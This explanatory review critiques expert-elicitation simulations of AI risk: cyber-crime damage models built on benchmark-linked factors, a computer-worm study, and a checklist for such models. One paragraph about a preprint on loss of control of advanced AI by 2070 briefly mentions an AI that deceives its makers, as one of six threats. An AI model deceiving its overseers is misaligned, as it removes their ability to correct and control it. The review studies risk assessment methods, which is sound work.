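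A critic of the models suggested describing the AI system to experts and asking them directly to estimate the total yearly damage. Experts could then allow for reactions that the models leave out, such as more criminals trying an attack that becomes very profitable, or firms spending more on defence as losses grow. The critic also objected to treating agreement on narrow questions as an advantage. Experts who agree about every part and still disagree about the total must disagree with the model, and a simulation that uses only their answers about the parts hides that disagreement.

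The modellers replied that in older studies, splitting a question into parts had improved estimates, though they conceded that multiplying the answers might undo that improvement. They also worried that experts asked for a total would each picture a different scenario. And a total alone doesn't show defenders where the risk comes from. They would like to ask for both the parts and the total, but said they had lacked the time and money.

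Both sides have a point, but the modellers could have asked the experts to estimate the total directly with little extra work. The nine experts were already answering 50 questions, and five more would have covered the total at every level of AI ability. A large gap between their estimates and the model's results would have been a sign of a mistake in the model's structure or of compounding errors. For example, if each of ten factors is 10% too high, their product is about 2.6 times the correct value.

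In a related field, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 forecasters for a total, the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities.

### Where the numbers come from

Data on cyber attacks are poor because criminals don't report their failures and victims often keep quiet. The modellers built the baseline from news, company reports and government figures, and had one expert review each model. They acknowledge that seeing a finished model may have anchored each reviewer's judgement.

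Tracing at least one input back to its source is a useful check. In the model, the average ransom is $165,000 per successful attack. The modellers started from an average payment of $106,000 in a security company's 2025 survey. They treated this as a median and multiplied it by the ratio of mean to median in an earlier survey, which gave about $550,000. They then assumed that 30% of victims pay. If the $106,000 was already a mean, the ransom would be only $32,000 per attack, and total damage per attack would be 16% lower. That change is small compared with the other uncertainties, so this input needs no further work.

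The link between benchmarks and crime matters far more. Each of the ten factors depends on one of two benchmarks, and the modellers admit that neither benchmark fits three of the factors well. They tied the size of the ransom to Cybench because its tasks include cryptography, but they note that ransom size is "likely not heavily correlated with either benchmark". An expert has to guess how an AI's Cybench score would change what victims pay.

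Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, as the modellers acknowledge. Yet the scenario with the largest increase from late-2025 AI is invoice fraud, which begins with deceptive emails. The AI panel's reasons for the increase are plausible, but they come from general knowledge about AI, not from the benchmark scores that are supposed to drive the model.

The modellers also had to turn a benchmark result into a level of ability. They ranked BountyBench's tasks by difficulty and assumed that an AI able to solve one task can solve all the easier ones. The best result they knew of didn't fit this assumption, because the AI had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. The modellers added these ranks to get 113, then looked for how many tasks, counting from the easiest, had ranks adding up to no more than that. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would exceed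 113, so they treated the AI as able to solve exactly the first 14 tasks, although it had solved only two of them. Murray and colleagues call the procedure imperfect and give no evidence that adding ranks measures ability.

The modellers also seem to have misapplied this rule to the human panel, which had estimated the effects of only five BountyBench tasks. They needed the hardest of those five with a rank number of 14 or less. The task they used is 13th in their text but 16th in their table of tasks. If the table is right, they should have used the task ranked 3rd, and the human panel's estimate for late-2025 AI is too high.

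### Curves, averages and an apparent fall in risk

The computer fits a beta distribution to each expert's answers about a probability and a PERT distribution to answers about quantities, such as the number of attackers. Both distributions have a hard upper limit. Murray and colleagues say that damage per attack probably has a long tail of rare, very costly cases, and that modeling this tail separately would be better. Without such a model, the upper ends of the damage ranges have little support.

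In the results table, the chances of a successful attack without and with AI were calculated differently, so the drop from 6.4% to 1.6% doesn't show that AI makes success less likely. The 6.4% is the product of nine best guesses, while the 1.6% is the peak of a simulated distribution. Multiplying the AI panel's nine most likely values gives 11.0%, which is the figure to compare with 6.4%. The peak is much lower because the simulated distribution is lopsided, with many small values and a few large ones. The two figures for yearly damage, $102 million and $103 million, aren't comparable either. The modellers avoid this problem in their main results by comparing means with means.

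Means can also mislead when the ranges behind them differ in width and symmetry. In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, late-2025 AI appears to reduce expected damage. The AI panel's stated reason was that unreliable tools could hinder attackers. But its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges it was given, and this alone can lower a mean.

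Suppose the baseline for attempts per year has a lowest value of 100, a most likely value of 200 and a highest value of 900. The PERT mean is (100 + 800 + 900)/6, or 300. If the panel thinks AI makes no difference and answers 150, 200 and 250, the mean drops to 200. Expected damage then falls by a third, even though the panel expected no change, because its estimates were more confident than the baseline. The modellers reported this effect. They could have avoided it by asking for a percentage change and applying it to the baseline distribution.

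### Factors that rise and fall together

In each run, the computer picks one expert at random and uses that expert's answers for every factor. This gives the experts equal weight and keeps each one's answers together. Suppose one expert expects 10 groups with 100 attempts each, and another expects 30 groups with 300 attempts each. Each run then has either 1,000 or 9,000 attempts, with an average of 5,000. Picking an expert separately for each factor would lower the average to 4,000 and produce some combinations neither expert believes in.

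For any one expert, though, the computer draws the factors independently. The experts estimated the probability of each step of an attack succeeding, assuming the previous step had succeeded. Multiplying these probabilities is valid if the experts took this to mean that all the earlier steps had succeeded. But an expert's errors on different steps may still be related, because if small firms' defences are weaker than the expert thinks, several steps are easier than the expert thinks.

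The published percentiles show how much dependence between the steps could matter. With late-2025 AI, the simulated chance of success has a 90% range from 0.4% to 15%. If all nine steps rose and fell together perfectly, with the same individual distributions, the range would be 0.03% to 51%. The modellers say that tying the steps to AI ability captures some of this dependence. It captures the part caused by the AI, but not the part caused by the victims' defences.

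The number of attackers and their chance of success are probably related too. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more criminals may try an attack if it works more often, and that they didn't model this. Suppose there are either 5 or 15 groups, with equal probability, and the chance of success is either 3% or 10%, also with equal probability. If the high values occur together, expected damage is 27% higher than if the two are independent. If the high value of one occurs with the low value of the other, perhaps because defenders respond to a wave of attacks, it is 27% lower. The modellers decided against copulas, which would have required further estimates from the experts, but they could still have reported both extremes.

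### Runs and sensitivity

The results for ransomware against smaller firms come from 100,000 draws. That is plenty, because the reported 95th percentile should be within about 0.14 percentage points of its correct position in the distribution. The table gives that percentile as $1,748,881,431.3670, to a hundredth of a cent, but "almost $2 billion" would be precise enough because the 90% range spans a factor of 200.

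The modellers use Shapley values on a logarithmic scale to measure how much each factor contributes to the increase in damage. On this scale, a factor that doubles counts twice as much as one that rises by 41%. The most important factor varies by scenario, but it is never the number of attempts per attacker. All the factors contribute similar amounts to the uncertainty.

The charts of these shares are easy to misread, because the modellers scale the shares in each scenario to add up to 100%, ignoring minus signs. A scenario in which risk hardly changed therefore has bars as tall as one in which it rose sharply. The analysis also keeps the model's structure fixed, so it can't show how much the results depend on the choice of benchmark or on the assumption that defenders don't respond.

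Comparing the two panels is a more revealing sensitivity test. The AI panel's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When these estimates were multiplied together, the human panel's increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the AI panel's. The panels can be compared in only one scenario. The other eight rely on the AI panel alone, and Murray and colleagues accept that those results may be systematically too low.

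### Validation and wording

To test whether an expert reviewer would notice mistakes, the modellers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. Murray and colleagues conclude that the process works as planned, at least for cyber attacks. This conclusion is too strong, because a reviewer who catches only 37% of such errors would still catch all three about 5% of the time.

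The modellers also checked whether the human experts who disagreed most with the group gave wider ranges, as they might if they recognised they could be wrong. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts. This tests consistency, not accuracy, since the whole group could be wrong. They found some suspicious answers this way or by inspection. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

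A check against outside data is more useful. The baseline implies that each ransomware group collects about $2.1 million a year. Scaling this up to all such criminals gives worldwide ransoms of about $600 million, reasonably close to an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024. But the check covers only ransoms, which make up a fifth of the modelled damage. The rest is the cost of recovery.

Nobody has yet compared the models' predictions about AI with actual attacks. Murray and colleagues suggest checking whether attacks per group rise once AI can solve all of BountyBench's tasks, because one of their ransomware models predicts a rise large enough for security firms to notice. They also plan to publish predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps people with hacking tasks. Both are good ideas, but for smaller firms the AI panel's most likely number of attempts rises only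 from 215 to 250, and so small a change would be hard to detect in such noisy data.

Murray and colleagues mostly word their claims carefully. They call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they recommend the models for setting priorities, where only the ranking matters. That ranking also needs support, and it depends on the AI panel, the poorly matched benchmarks and the effect of narrower ranges. The charts need careful reading too, because their error bars cover only the middle half of the draws. For the human panel, the mean lies above the error bar, so more than three quarters of the draws are below the mean.

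### Two other simulations of AI risk

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) studied malicious programs that spread by themselves and destroy data. They modelled attackers' ability, their willingness and the resulting damage separately, and also asked security experts and skilled forecasters for overall estimates in a pilot survey.

Survey respondents estimated what would happen if the AI ability needed to build the hardest part of such a program became widely available. Under that assumption, the median probability of at least one attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and median expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. Anyone can check whether an attack that large happens in 2026, but not the expected damage, because it is an average over possible years. GovAI, which published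 the study, warns that the estimates are highly uncertain because the sample was small and the evidence fragmentary.

A preprint from June 2026 makes a much less cautious estimate on a much harder question. It gives a 12.8% probability that humans will lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% range from 11.3% to 14.4%. The model has six threats, such as an AI that deceives its makers, and safeguards that might stop each one. The probabilities come from published opinion. The simulation gives each probability a triangular distribution, draws them all independently and adds up the risks from the six threats.

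The range is narrow mostly because the six starting probabilities were drawn independently. When the researchers set all six to their lowest values, the result was about 8.2%, and with the highest values it was 17.9%, both well outside the 90% range. Since the six probabilities come from much the same body of opinion, they could easily be too high or too low together. According to the preprint, the result also agrees with expert estimates, but that is hardly a test of the simulation because experts supplied the inputs.

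A more serious problem is that the preprint's formula multiplies severity by the 12.8% chance of losing control, but the preprint reports the result, 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10, as the expected severity if control is lost. It concludes that safeguards would prevent most of the harm. Dividing 1.85 by 12.8% to undo the multiplication gives about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds up six consequences that can occur together. The low score therefore does not support the claim about safeguards.

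### A review checklist

These questions apply to any simulation built on expert opinion. Inputs and dependence usually deserve the most time.

| Part | Questions to ask | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Could somebody check it later? Is it an average, or what might happen in an actual year? | Claims about actual years from a model without chance events |
| Structure | Which steps and reactions are missing? What total do experts give when asked directly? | Modellers chose the cases where they expected the effect |
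| Inputs | Who supplied each number, and from what evidence? | An indicator that doesn't measure the input it sets |
| Distributions | Who chose the curves? Have the experts seen what they imply about extremes? | A mean that moves because a range became narrower |
| Dependence | Which inputs could be wrong in the same direction? What is the result if they are? | Independent draws without a stated reason |
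| Runs | How much does the result change with a new random seed? | More digits than the inputs justify |
| Sensitivity | What happens with other experts, curves or equations? | Tests that vary only the values inside one model |
| Validation | Which actual outcomes has anybody compared with the model? | Agreement with the same opinions that supplied the inputs |
| Wording | Do the conclusions include the main assumptions? How much do the error bars cover? | Advice against using the numbers, followed by conclusions that need them |
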